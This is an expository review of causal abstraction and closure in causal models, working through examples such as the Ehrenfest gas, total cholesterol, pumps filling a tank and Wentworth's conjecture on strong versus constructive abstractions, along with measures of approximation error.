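Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by comparing two groupings of pasts. The ε-machine of Z groups the pasts of Z by their forecasts of Z, while what they call the υ-machine (upsilon, for "underlying") groups the pasts of X by their forecasts of Z. Z is causally closed if the states of the two machines correspond one to one. They prove that this condition is equivalent to equal information, though it looks stronger. If Z predicts itself as well as X predicts it, then the causal states of Z are a sufficient summary of the past of X. Both groupings are minimal, so they must coincide.

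The definition of causal closure refers only to forecasts, although the review *Emergence* (2025) explains it as the ability to control a system at the large scale without any information about the lower level. Rosas and colleagues warn that the definition has implications for interventions only if X is fully observed, or if the conditional probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. Suppose a passage connects two chambers of gas, and the tap in it has always been open. In every record so far, the number of molecules on the left may predict its own future as well as the full state does, but closing the tap changes that future without changing the current number.

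Computational closure is weaker, requiring only that the causal states of Z be a function of the causal states of X, so that merging states of the low-level machine gives the high-level machine. When Z depends only on the present state of X, informational closure implies computational closure. Rosas and colleagues use a four-state chain to show that the converse fails. States 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the summary that calls 1 and 2 "low" and 3 and 4 "high" produces a sequence of fair coin flips. The best predictor of these flips from their own past has a single state, which is a function of anything, so the summary is computationally closed. Yet someone who knows the present state of the chain can predict the next value of the summary with certainty, so the high-level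 model loses one bit of predictive information at every step.

### A gas in two chambers

The Ehrenfest model, one of the examples in the same paper, has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule chosen at random moves to the other chamber with probability q. The low-level state lists the chamber of every molecule, and the summary is the number z in the left chamber. This number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. With 30 of 40 molecules on the left, the probabilities are 0.75q and 0.25q, whichever 30 they are. So the chain is strongly lumpable and the count is closed, and one can simulate the count without tracking individual molecules.

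Closure holds here because the molecules obey identical rules. Swapping any two of them leaves the dynamics unchanged, so all arrangements with the same count give the same forecast of later counts. A follow-up, *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), defines an emergent level by informational closure.

A system can have many closed levels. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk on a network whose nodes form tightly knit communities. The walker's current community is a closed summary, and so is the size of that community, which discards more information. A constant is always closed because there is nothing to predict, and pure noise is closed because nothing in the past helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with such cases by comparing ε-machines instead of summaries. Constants and noise both have one-state machines, which marks them as trivial, and two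 summaries with equivalent machines count as the same computation.

*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) applies the same questions to artificial neural networks. It examines whether a few large-scale quantities can obey closed equations while a network learns, which could make it possible to predict training without following every parameter. It states conditions for exact closure and tests the resulting equations on a finite-width network of ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron. For more general networks, where exact closure may not be possible, it suggests approximate models.

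### From independence to closure, but not back

Independence given a summary implies closure. Let g(Y) be any summary of the distant variables Y. If P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), then adding up the probabilities of all values of Y with the same g(Y) gives

P(g(Y) | X) = P(g(Y) | f(X)).

So the details of X don't improve a forecast of the distant summary. This is closure across space if Y is another chunk of the world, and closure over time if Y is the whole future of the system. The predicted summary must be a function of Y, so the earlier photograph of a ball isn't a counterexample, because the ball's later position isn't a function of the photograph.

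One of the neural models in *Software in the natural world* satisfies both conditions. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory, made of on-off units whose connections store a set of patterns. The summary is a list of numbers Z₁, …, Zₘ that measure how closely the current activity resembles each stored pattern. With the standard connection strengths, the input to unit j is

hⱼ = Σ pⱼᵏ Zₖ,

where pⱼᵏ is the value of unit j in pattern k and the sum runs over the patterns. These inputs fix the probabilities of the entire next state, so the present activity is independent of the future given the resemblances. Closure follows.

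In the Ehrenfest gas, closure holds without independence. Given the current count, the molecules' positions don't help predict future counts, but they do help predict future positions. Suppose there are 40 molecules, 20 on each side, one of them is dyed, and q = 1. Someone who knows only the count gives the dyed molecule a probability of 0.5 of being on the left after the next step, while someone who has just seen it on the left gives 0.975.

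A change to the earlier two-chunk example isolates the difference. Suppose B's private bit s is a copy of A's private bit r instead of a separate coin flip. The signals a and b are unaffected. Given a, the bit r still doesn't help predict b, and given b, the bit s doesn't help predict a, so a high-level model that contains only the signals is closed.

It is no longer an abstraction by Wentworth's criterion. The chunks now share 1.531 bits, of which the signals carry only 0.531. The product formula gives a probability of 0.1125 to the state in which all four bits are 1, but the true probability is 0.225. It also gives 0.1125 to each state with equal signals but different private bits, and these states never occur. Each of chunk A's four states leads to a different forecast of B, so the smallest adequate summary of A is the whole chunk.

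| Summary of A | Summary of B | Closed? | Information about B that A's summary misses (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | yes | 1.531 |
| signal a | signal b | yes | 1 |
| private bit r | private bit s | yes | 0.531 |
| signal a | private bit s | no | 1 |
| both bits | both bits | yes | 0 |

Closure tests a summary only against other summaries, so it rules out only the mismatched pair, and a modeller can satisfy it by leaving the same thing out on both sides. Independence given a summary tests the summary against everything at a distance, including variables left out of the high-level model, which makes it harder to satisfy by leaving things out. But it can also force the summary to keep an unimportant detail, because a single exact copy of that detail far away is enough to require it.

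*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) defines emergence by the existence of a coarse description that remains predictive after most of the microscopic detail is gone. The physicist Jess Riedel made a similar point in a comment on Wentworth's programme. Wentworth had attributed the importance of quantities like temperature, pressure and momentum to their local conservation. Riedel replied that this left out the feature physicists often consider most important in practice, which is that these quantities predict themselves. Most variables for describing a fluid depend on too many others to be predictable on their own, but hydrodynamic variables have closed equations of motion, sometimes with a random term. The remaining degrees of freedom are so close to random that nobody needs to simulate them.

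The alignment researcher Erik Jenner replied that he had arrived at much the same idea himself and had discussed it with Wentworth. Jenner recalled Wentworth saying that his approach was deliberately different from defining abstractions by predictability, but added that he might have misunderstood him.

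## Causal abstraction: when interventions agree at both levels

Total cholesterol adds together two quantities with opposite effects, the "bad" cholesterol that low-density lipoprotein carries and the "good" cholesterol that high-density lipoprotein carries. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used it in 2004 to show that an intervention on a summary can be ambiguous. In a simplified version with invented numbers, L and H record whether each kind is high (1) or low (0), and the total is T = L + H. If someone sets L and H, the probability of heart disease is

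0.3 + 0.5L − 0.2H.

A total of 0 gives a disease probability of 0.3, and a total of 2 gives 0.6. But the total can be set to 1 in two ways: L = 1 and H = 0 gives a probability of 0.8, while L = 0 and H = 1 gives 0.1. So "the effect of T = 1" is undefined until we specify which of the two is meant. An observer can still measure the disease rate among people whose total is 1, but that rate depends on what proportion of them have high L rather than high H, and a treatment may change that proportion.

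### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues call their definition of agreement between two causal models an exact transformation. It uses two maps. The value map τ turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model, so it gathers all the summaries into one function. The intervention map ω turns each low-level intervention on an agreed list into a high-level intervention. The transformation is exact if, for every intervention i on the list,

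P_high(· | do(ω(i))) = τ[P_low(· | do(i))].

Intervening in the low-level model and then summarising (right) must match intervening directly in the high-level model (left), as with the heated gas. Every allowed high-level intervention must also be the translation, under the map ω, of at least one low-level intervention. Finally, ω must preserve order, so that adding settings to a low-level intervention never removes a setting from its translation.

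*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the definition with 99 people who vote on a proposal after a campaign that can run two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, each vote and the number of votes in favour. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with the totals for three groups of 33, and the overall count with the winning side. The only allowed interventions are on the advertisements, and ω leaves them unchanged. With suitable probabilities for the high-level background variables, running an advertisement then has the same effect on the group totals in both models.

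Beckers and Halpern assume that everyone in a group responds to the advertisements with the same probabilities. Exactness doesn't require this, because the group's high-level background variable can contain everything that distinguishes its members. But exactness does depend on ruling out interventions on single voters. Making voter 3 vote yes shifts the probabilities of the group's possible totals without fixing the total, and no allowed high-level intervention does that.

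Another of their examples, which they take from Rubenstein and colleagues, shows what goes wrong with cholesterol. The causes X₁, …, Xₙ and effects Y₁, …, Yₘ are numbers related by

Yᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ Xⱼ + Vᵢ,

where the sum runs over j and Vᵢ is noise. The summaries are the average cause and the average effect. Suppose that each cause has the same total influence on the effects, so that adding up aᵢⱼ over i gives the same number a for every j. Then the average effect equals an/m times the average cause, plus the average noise, and it doesn't matter which causes produced that average. In the cholesterol example the two influences are 0.5 and −0.2. If both were 0.15, totals of 0 and 2 would still give 0.3 and 0.6, and a total of 1 would always give 0.45.

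A shorter list of interventions also removes the ambiguity. If treatments can only set L and H to (0,0), (1,0) or (1,1), each total arises in only one way, and a total of 1 gives 0.8. A model with just T and the disease is then exact, but only for those treatments.

### Agreement in every context

Beckers and Halpern think this definition accepts far too much. If we fix the background variables of any two models, say one of an election and one of a thermostat, and allow no interventions, each model has only one outcome. If τ maps every state of the election model to the thermostat model's one outcome, the thermostat model is an exact transformation of the election model, and the same construction works in reverse.

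Two different causal models can give the same probabilities even when every intervention is allowed. Suppose half the patients with a disease survive. In one model, a drug does nothing. In another, the drug saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived. In both models the survival rate is 50 percent with or without the drug, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

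Beckers and Halpern therefore introduce uniform transformations. The high-level model is a uniform transformation of the low-level one if, for every probability distribution over the low-level background variables, some distribution over the high-level ones makes the transformation exact. They call a setting u of the background variables a context. If M(u, i) is the state that a model reaches in context u after intervention i, their condition amounts to the existence of a map τ_U from low-level to high-level contexts such that

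τ(M_low(u, i)) = M_high(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every intervention i on the list.

The proof starts with a distribution that gives probability 1 to a single context u. Each intervention then has only one possible low-level outcome, and the high-level distribution must give probability 1 to the contexts that reproduce it. If the list of interventions is countable, the set of contexts that reproduce all the outcomes also has probability 1, so at least one such context exists, and τ_U can map u to it. Conversely, such a map carries any low-level distribution over to the high-level contexts, and the resulting transformation is exact.

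The two drug models fail this test because a patient who would survive with or without the drug has no counterpart in the model where the drug reverses every patient's outcome. Contrary to Beckers and Halpern's claim, uniformity allows pairs like the election and the thermostat, since a map τ that sends every low-level state to the same high-level state satisfies the equation in every context. Their next definition excludes such pairs by requiring τ to be surjective, meaning that every high-level state is the summary of at least one low-level state.

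### Letting the value map fix the intervention map

Choosing ω freely can also hide a difference in causal structure between two models. Suppose that in one model a lamp follows its switch, and in another the switch and the lamp are unconnected. The only interventions allowed in the first model set the switch, and the only ones allowed in the second set the switch and the lamp to the same position. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other. The map τ leaves every state unchanged, while ω translates "switch on" as "switch on and lamp on". Beckers and Halpern object that the two maps conflict. If the states mean the same thing in both models, setting the switch in one should correspond to setting the switch in the other.

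They therefore derive ω from τ. An intervention X ← x fixes some variables and leaves the rest open. Let Rst(x) be the set of all states that agree with it, whether or not the model's equations could produce them. Then

ω_τ(X ← x) = (Y ← y) if τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

In other words, summarising all the states that the low-level intervention leaves open must give exactly the states that the high-level intervention leaves open. If no high-level intervention meets this condition, ω_τ is undefined for that low-level intervention. In the election, setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting the group's total. Setting only 32 of them leaves two totals possible, so it has no high-level counterpart.

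The high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level one if τ is surjective, some surjective map of contexts satisfies the equation for uniform transformations with ω_τ in place of ω, and the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones. Surjectivity also prevents the high-level model from being more detailed than the low-level one. Without it, someone could add a master switch to a model, write arbitrary equations for what happens when the switch is off, and get a uniform transformation from the original model to the new one by mapping every original state to a state where the switch is on.

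Total cholesterol is not a τ-abstraction if both ways of setting the total to 1 are allowed. The map ω_τ translates both as T ← 1. Since one gives disease with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1, their outcomes must differ in contexts with a combined probability of at least 0.7. In each of those contexts, T ← 1 has only one high-level outcome, which can't match both.

### Strong abstraction

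A modeller can still get agreement by leaving out interventions on which the two models disagree. Strong abstraction removes that choice by requiring that the low-level list contain all interventions for which ω_τ is defined, that their translations include every possible high-level intervention, and that the two models agree on all of them.

Some reasonable summaries fail this test. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object with a mass m, velocity v and height h, and a high-level model that records only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. If the velocity and height are both 1, raising the mass from 1 to 2 doubles the energies, from 0.5 and 9.81 to 1 and 19.62. But ω_τ maps "set the mass to 2" to no intervention, because an object with that mass can still have any pair of energies. The energies do form a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions, apart from doing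 nothing, set the mass, velocity and height all at once.

In another example, the high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 × 100 grid. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. An intervention on the pixels can fix both counts, but can't fix just one and leave the other entirely free, so some high-level interventions have no low-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern nevertheless count this as a τ-abstraction. On a strict reading, it isn't one if the high-level model treats counts of 5,000 and 0 as a possible state. No grid has those counts, so τ would not be surjective.

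A third example has three bits, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and two summaries. Y₁ is 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and Y₂ is 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1. Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, but X₃ causes a problem because it affects both high-level variables. If the three bits are independent fair coins, both summaries are 0 with probability 1/8. Setting X₃ to 0 raises this probability to 1/4, but ω_τ again translates that as no intervention, because X₁ and X₂ can still produce every pair of summaries.

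### Constructive abstraction

In the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, no low-level variable has such a double role. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction for which one can sort the low-level variables into separate groups Z₁, …, Zₙ, one for each high-level variable, and possibly a leftover group that the high-level model ignores. The value map then splits into one map per group:

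τ(x) = (τ₁(z₁), …, τₙ(zₙ)).

Beckers and Halpern expect this kind of abstraction to arise most often in practice, and *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) calls it the most common type.

In a small example, two pumps, A and B, fill a tank. Each is on (1) or off (0), and the water level is W = A + B + R, where R is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. The tank floods when W is 2 or more. A lamp lights when pump A is on. Background variables determine whether it rains and, when nobody intervenes, whether each pump runs.

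The high-level model has only the number of running pumps, N, and a variable F that is 1 if the tank floods. Its equation for F is

F = 1 if N + R ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.

The group for N contains A and B, the group for F contains W, and the lamp belongs to no group. The map of contexts preserves the rain and gives the number of pumps that would run by default.

| Low-level intervention | Number of settings | High-level intervention | Outcome in both models |
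|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | none | N has its default value, and F = 1 if N + R ≥ 2 |
| set both pumps | 4 | set N to A + B | F = 1 if N + R ≥ 2 |
| set the water level | 4 | set F to 1 if W ≥ 2, otherwise to 0 | N keeps its default value |
| set both pumps and the water level | 16 | set N and F | N and F have the chosen values |

These 25 low-level interventions cover all 12 high-level ones, and the models agree each time. Forcing the lamp on or off as well in each case brings the total to 75 interventions but never changes N or F. The remaining 60 interventions set only one pump. Turning on pump A alone, for example, leaves N at 1 or 2, so ω_τ is undefined and the high-level model makes no prediction.

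Unlike T = 1 in the cholesterol example, N = 1 has a definite effect. Whichever pump is running, the tank floods if it rains and stays below the limit if it doesn't. If pump A were twice as powerful, so that W = 2A + B + R, N = 1 would no longer have a definite effect. Pump A alone would flood the tank even in dry weather, while pump B alone would flood it only in the rain. Replacing N with the pumps' total inflow, 2A + B, wouldn't merge any of the four pump settings, because each gives a different total.

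The definition is also strict about what a modeller may leave out. Suppose the pumps fill the tank through a pipe whose flow is V = A + B, and W = V + R. Leaving the pipe out of the high-level model looks harmless. But if someone sets V directly, the water level changes, while ω_τ translates this as no intervention, because τ doesn't use V. Taken literally, then, Beckers and Halpern's definition allows a modeller to leave out only variables like the lamp, which have no effect on the high-level variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* states the condition only for interventions that set whole groups:

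τ[P_low(· | do(π(S) = s))] = P_high(· | do(S = τ(s))),

where S is any set of high-level variables that the model computes, π(S) contains all the low-level variables in their groups, and s is any setting of those. In this form, a high-level model can skip intermediate steps such as the flow in the pipe.

### Three operations

Geiger and colleagues show how to build the maps of a constructive abstraction from three simpler operations. Marginalisation drops variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. A variable merge combines each group of variables into one variable, whose values are all the combinations of the old values. A value merge then treats some of these values as the same.

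In the pump example, marginalisation removes the lamp. A variable merge combines A and B into a pair with the values (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Finally, a value merge turns (0,1) and (1,0) into "one pump", the water levels 0 and 1 into "no flood", and 2 and 3 into "flood". To prove the general case, we marginalise the leftover group, merge each of the other groups into one variable, and merge any values that a group's map sends to the same output.

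Merging the two pumps into one variable keeps the full state but removes the option of intervening on one pump alone. Merging variables can also create a loop. If A causes B and B causes C, combining A and C gives a variable that both affects B and depends on it. For merging values, Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecks because the target is crimson would be misleading, since it would also peck at a scarlet one. Merging all the shades of red into one value gives the explanation a cause at the right level of detail.

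The three operations produce a high-level model, but not necessarily a correct one. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, X is 0 or 1, and Y = X + 2. If the two values of X are merged into one, the new variable can no longer determine Y. When X = 0, the low-level model gives Y = 2, but the new model's equations permit both 2 and 3. Geiger and colleagues leave the exact conditions under which the operations give a constructive abstraction to future work.

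One case that they present as a success also fails. A small network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, using three internal variables:

- Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- Y₃ = x₁ + x₂

Half the sum of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ is the larger input. The abstraction drops Y₃ and combines Y₁ and Y₂ into one bit that records which input is larger. The high-level algorithm then copies that input to the output, which gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. But if both inputs are 1 and someone sets Y₁ to 5 and Y₂ to 0, the network outputs ½(5 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 3.5, while the high-level algorithm outputs 1. They disagree because the network's output depends on the size of the difference, which one bit can't record.

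### Category-theoretic versions

Eigil Rischel reformulated causal abstraction in 2020 using category theory, the mathematics of maps that can be chained together. His abstractions consist of a set of relevant low-level variables, a map that assigns each of them to a high-level variable, and a function α for each high-level variable that translates the values of its group. The definition therefore includes the groups, so they don't need an extra condition on τ. The consistency condition compares tables of probabilities P(Y | do(X)) in the two models. Applying the low-level table and then translating the result must give the same distribution as translating first and then applying the high-level table. Because this compares distributions rather than individual contexts, it can't distinguish the useless drug from the one that reverses every patient's outcome. *Causal Abstraction Learning based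 on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) therefore adds a map between background variables to define constructive abstraction in these terms. The categorical approach is particularly useful for building abstractions in several steps, because it lets one work out how the errors of approximate steps combine.

More recent categorical work has separated two reasons for merging values. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, consider a chain A → B → C and a summary f(B). One can merge values of B that have the same effect on the summary of C, which is the causal counterpart of strong lumpability in a Markov chain. Or one can merge values of B according to how they respond to A, so that

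P(b | a) = P(f(b) | a) P(b | f(b)).

The second condition is independence given a summary, applied to a variable and its cause.

For the election, this would mean that once we know a group's total, we learn nothing more from the advertisements about who voted yes. If people vote independently, the condition holds when each advertisement multiplies everyone's odds of voting yes by the same factor, even if some voters were keener on the proposal to begin with. It fails if an advertisement persuades only half the group, because a yes vote is then more likely to have come from that half. The group totals can still form a constructive abstraction in that case.

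### Must a strong abstraction be constructive?

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong τ-abstraction is also constructive, perhaps given "a few minor technical conditions" that they do not specify. Their example with three bits makes this plausible, because two high-level variables depended on the same low-level variable and the abstraction failed to be strong.

Wentworth doubted the conjecture because scientists often describe the same system with different variables. A particle model of a fluid gives the position and momentum of each particle, while a fluid model gives the density of mass and momentum at each place. Since particles move around, no fixed group of particle variables corresponds to any one place, so the fluid model can't be a constructive abstraction of the particle model. But he thought it would still be a τ-abstraction.

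He later withdrew the example, having concluded that the fluid model isn't a τ-abstraction of the particle model and that the definition applies much less widely than he had thought. One obstacle, as with the pixel counts, is that τ is not surjective. If three particles move between two cells, the numbers in the cells always add up to three, so no low-level state corresponds to three particles in each cell. At least in its simplest form, the definition therefore excludes one of the most successful coarse models in physics.

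Englberger and Dhami give two other counterexamples, motivated by neural networks that represent concepts as directions in activation space. In the first, two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions that don't line up with the variables A and B, such as A + B and A − B. This isn't a strong abstraction, because no setting of A or B fixes the sum and leaves the difference free. In the second, three concepts correspond to directions in a plane. Their values can't vary independently, so τ is not surjective and the example isn't even a τ-abstraction.

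Wentworth's replacement for the fluid example works better. In its simplest form, the low-level model has two bits, X₁ and X₂, and a switch σ that determines whether Y₁ and Y₂ copy them in order or swapped. The high-level model has the same two bits and their copies in the original order, Z₁ and Z₂. The map τ uses σ to compute Z₁ and Z₂ from Y₁ and Y₂, undoing the swap if there was one.

This is a strong abstraction. Fixing σ to "in order" and setting Y₁ sets Z₁ alone. Changing σ alone has no effect at the high level, because τ undoes the change. Setting Y₁ without fixing σ might determine either Z₁ or Z₂, so ω_τ is undefined there. Setting both Y₁ and Y₂ to the same value sets both Z₁ and Z₂ to that value, whatever σ is. If the two values differ and σ is free, ω_τ is again undefined. But the abstraction isn't constructive, since Z₁ and Z₂ both depend on σ, Y₁ and Y₂. No other grouping of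 the variables would make it constructive, because σ determines whether Y₁ responds to X₁ or to X₂.

Wentworth's own version added independent noise to each Y, and he asked readers to look for holes in it. The noise is a problem because Beckers and Halpern require agreement in every context, and changing σ pairs each X with a different noise term. The high-level outcome can then change in a particular context even though its probabilities stay the same. Without the noise, the example satisfies their definition, so the conjecture is false unless the unspecified technical conditions exclude such cases. Wentworth had also suggested letting the groups depend on the values of the low-level variables, which would cover this example because each Z has its own Y once σ is known.

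*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves the conjecture for the important case where both models and the map τ are linear and no two causal paths cancel. The proof shows that, under these assumptions, different high-level variables depend on non-overlapping sets of low-level variables. It doesn't cover the switch example, because τ is not linear there. Nobody appears to have proved a general version with the technical conditions spelled out, and Englberger and Dhami still called the claim a conjecture in 2025.

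## When interventions with the same summary have different effects

Giving each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables is not enough to make an abstraction constructive. Total cholesterol, T = L + H, has its own group, but a total of 1 still leads to heart disease with probability 0.8 if L is high and 0.1 if H is high. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give a formal statement of the requirement it breaks, the abstract invariance condition. Let Fᵢ(v, u) be the values that the low-level equations give to group i when their inputs come from the state v and the context is u. The condition is that

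τᵢ(Fᵢ(v, u)) = τᵢ(Fᵢ(v′, u)) whenever τ(v) = τ(v′),

for every group i and every context u. So two states with the same summary must have the same effect on every summary. It resembles the lumpability condition for Markov chains, with equations in place of transition probabilities.

To test the total, suppose each person has a background number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and gets heart disease if U is below 0.3 + 0.5L − 0.2H. Someone with U = 0.5 gets the disease if only L is high, but not if only H is high. Both states have a total of 1 but they lead to different outcomes, so the total violates the condition. Even if both states made 45 percent of people ill, the total would still violate the condition if they were not the same people.

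Xia and Bareinboim point out that people who use abstractions generally assume the condition holds and can rarely check it, because checking requires the true low-level equations. Any method that compresses data without regard to causes is likely to violate the condition, since discarding a single detail that affects downstream variables is enough to break it.

### Refusing or refining

A modeller can leave the effect of setting the total to 1 undefined. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give this as one reason for attaching a list of allowed interventions to a causal model. They doubt, for example, that it means anything to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant. In the cholesterol model, setting the total to 0 or 2 can stay on the list, since each total arises in only one way. The model can still describe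 people whose total happens to be 1, because its background variables can record which kind they have. But it can't be used to predict the effect of any treatment that leaves people with one kind high and the other low.

The modeller could instead refine the summary by splitting the total of 1 into two values. In this example, though, the four settings of L and H have four different risks, so the refined summary is just the original pair. A coarser summary works in Xia and Bareinboim's own version, where the risk is 0.9 if L is high and H is low, and 0.1 in the other three cases. Recording only whether or not L is high while H is low meets the condition with two values, although the total, which has three, doesn't meet it.

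Someone who doesn't know the equations can look for a suitable grouping in data. Xia and Bareinboim describe how Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt compared grouping the states x of a cause by their forecast P(Y | x), as a minimal sufficient statistic does, with grouping them by their effect P(Y | do(x)). Chalupka and his co-authors proved that the grouping by effect is almost always the coarser one, so two states with the same forecast of Y almost always have the same effect on Y. Independence given a summary therefore almost always constrains the effects of interventions too, even though it is a condition on observed probabilities alone.

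But the theorem applies only when the forecasts are exactly equal. Suppose people with high L exercise more, which brings the observed disease rates of the two kinds to 0.46 and 0.45. The theorem then doesn't rule out effects of 0.8 and 0.1, and a researcher with a few thousand patients would probably merge the two kinds.

### Accepting an error

Beckers and colleagues think that high-level models in science are in general only approximate. Their main example is a model that other researchers learned from wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific. One of its high-level states corresponds to El Niño, and its predictions are informative but not exact. For such cases, Beckers and colleagues define the error of a high-level model as the largest value of

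d(τ(M_low(u, i)), M_high(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)))

over all contexts u and allowed interventions i, using whichever map of contexts τ_U makes this largest value smallest. The modeller chooses the distance d between high-level states, and can give no weight to variables that don't matter for the purpose. Suppose d is 1 if the model is wrong about heart disease and 0 otherwise. Then the total has an error of 1, the maximum, because whatever the model predicts for a person with U = 0.5, one of the two ways of reaching a total of 1 contradicts it.

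A second version, for probabilistic models, averages the distance over contexts for each intervention, then takes the largest average. If the high-level model gives disease a probability p between 0.1 and 0.8 when T = 1, it must be wrong about at least a fraction 0.8 − p of people when L is high and p − 0.1 when H is high. The best choice is p = 0.45, which gives an error of 0.35 in both cases, so no model that contains only the total can do better.

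Rischel's error compares probabilities instead of outcomes, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions that his consistency condition requires to be equal. For two distributions with average M, this distance is the square root of the mean of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from M. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023), by Zennaro and colleagues, defines the overall error as the largest error over all interventional distributions. The best prediction for T = 1 by this measure is about 0.43, and the error is 0.33.

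Rischel's error between the useless drug and the drug that reverses every patient's outcome is zero, because all the probabilities match. But the averaged error of Beckers and colleagues is at least 0.5, because however we pair up the patients of the two models, each pair has different outcomes either with the drug or without it. This contradicts their claim that the averaged error is zero whenever the two models' distributions agree after every intervention.

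Worst cases can also be too pessimistic. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F, which someone could in principle do by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Nobody plans for that, because a heater with a fan spreads the warmth fairly evenly. They therefore let the modeller assign a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention, and average the distance over those ways as well. Suppose nine out of ten treatments that set the total to 1 do so with high L. The table gives the smallest possible error for each prediction.

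| Predicted risk for T = 1 | Error for the worse way of reaching T = 1 | Jensen–Shannon distance for the worse way | Error averaged over treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

The true disease rate among people who receive these treatments is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, but a prediction of 0.8 has a smaller averaged error than a prediction of 0.73. The measure compares outcomes person by person, so a model does best by predicting the disease rate under the more common treatment.

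### Errors in a chain of models

Modellers often simplify in several steps, for example from molecules to a grid of temperatures and then to a single average. If each step's error is a distance between probability distributions, the total error is at most the sum of the steps' errors. This holds at least for the Jensen–Shannon distance, because summarising two distributions further never increases the distance between them. The second summary map therefore can't enlarge the first step's error, and the triangle inequality gives the bound. Two steps with worst-case errors of 0.1 and 0.05 have a total error of at most 0.15, as long as the second step covers every intervention the first passes to it. Rischel and Weichwald develop a category-theoretic treatment of such chains in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021).

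The person-by-person errors of Beckers and colleagues are less predictable, because the modeller chooses a separate distance at each level. They prove that an exact abstraction followed by an approximation with error α has an error of at most α. If the approximation comes first, the bound is kα, where k is the largest factor by which the summary map stretches the distance between the approximate model's states and the true ones. k can be large. In the pump example, a simulation that gets the water level wrong by only 0.01 can put it at 1.99 instead of 2 and miss a flood. If the distance between "flood" and "no flood" is 1, then k is 100.

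Physicists derive the ideal gas law by first pretending that molecules collide without friction and then replacing kinetic energy with temperature. This is an approximation at the low level followed by an exact abstraction. Beckers and colleagues prove that every approximate abstraction can be viewed this way if its value map works group by group. For example, the total-cholesterol model that predicts 0.45 is an exact abstraction of an imaginary body in which either kind of cholesterol alone gives a risk of 0.45. The reverse order, an exact abstraction followed by an error at the high level, isn't always possible. In a chain A → B → C with A and C in one group and B in another, each high-level variable would have to affect the other, so no model without loops is exact.

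### Averaging over the low-level interventions

Xia and Bareinboim keep the ambiguous summary and change what it means to intervene on it. They split each low-level variable X into its summary and a remainder, which together determine X. The summary stays in the high-level model, while the remainder becomes a background variable. For cholesterol, the remainder records which kind is high when the total is 1. When someone sets the summary to a value h, the model draws the low-level value x at random with probability

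P(x | τ(x) = h, causes of X).

This is how common x is among cases where, without any intervention, the summary is h and the causes of X have the same values. The formula also accounts for any unobserved causes that X shares with other variables. The high-level equations then rebuild X from the two parts and apply the low-level equations to it. Setting T to 1 thus becomes a random choice between high L and high H. If the two are equally common, the probability of disease is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.45.

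Xia and Bareinboim call the result a projected abstraction. They also considered other ways to settle the ambiguity. Always choosing the same low-level value, or the one with the largest effect, would be arbitrary, and weighting the values equally would not account for the fact that one could be much more common. Using the value each person would have had without the intervention is more appealing, but it doesn't work for someone whose total would have been 0 or 2, and it requires information that nobody can observe after an intervention.

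Their example of why the causes of X matter involves two insurance companies, each selling two cheap plans and an expensive one. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under cheap plan A and 0.1 under cheap plan B. The first company sells plan A to 40 percent of its customers and plan B to 10 percent, and the second company does the reverse. An intervention that makes a customer of the first company take "a cheap plan" therefore assigns plan A four times out of five, and the claim succeeds with probability 0.74. For the second company the probability is 0.26.

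In the low-level model the company affects the claim only through the plan, but the high-level model needs an additional arrow from the company to the claim. Someone who knows only that a plan is cheap can still learn from the company which plan it probably is. This matters for grouped causal graphs, which have one node for each group of variables and an arrow wherever a member of one group affects a member of another. If the abstract invariance condition holds, the grouped graph is enough for drawing causal conclusions at the high level. If it fails for a variable X, Xia and Bareinboim add three kinds of connection:

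- from each cause of X to each effect of X
- between any two effects of X, to show that they now share a hidden cause
- between each effect of X and both X itself and any variable that shares a hidden cause with X

They prove that the enlarged graph contains exactly the connections it needs.

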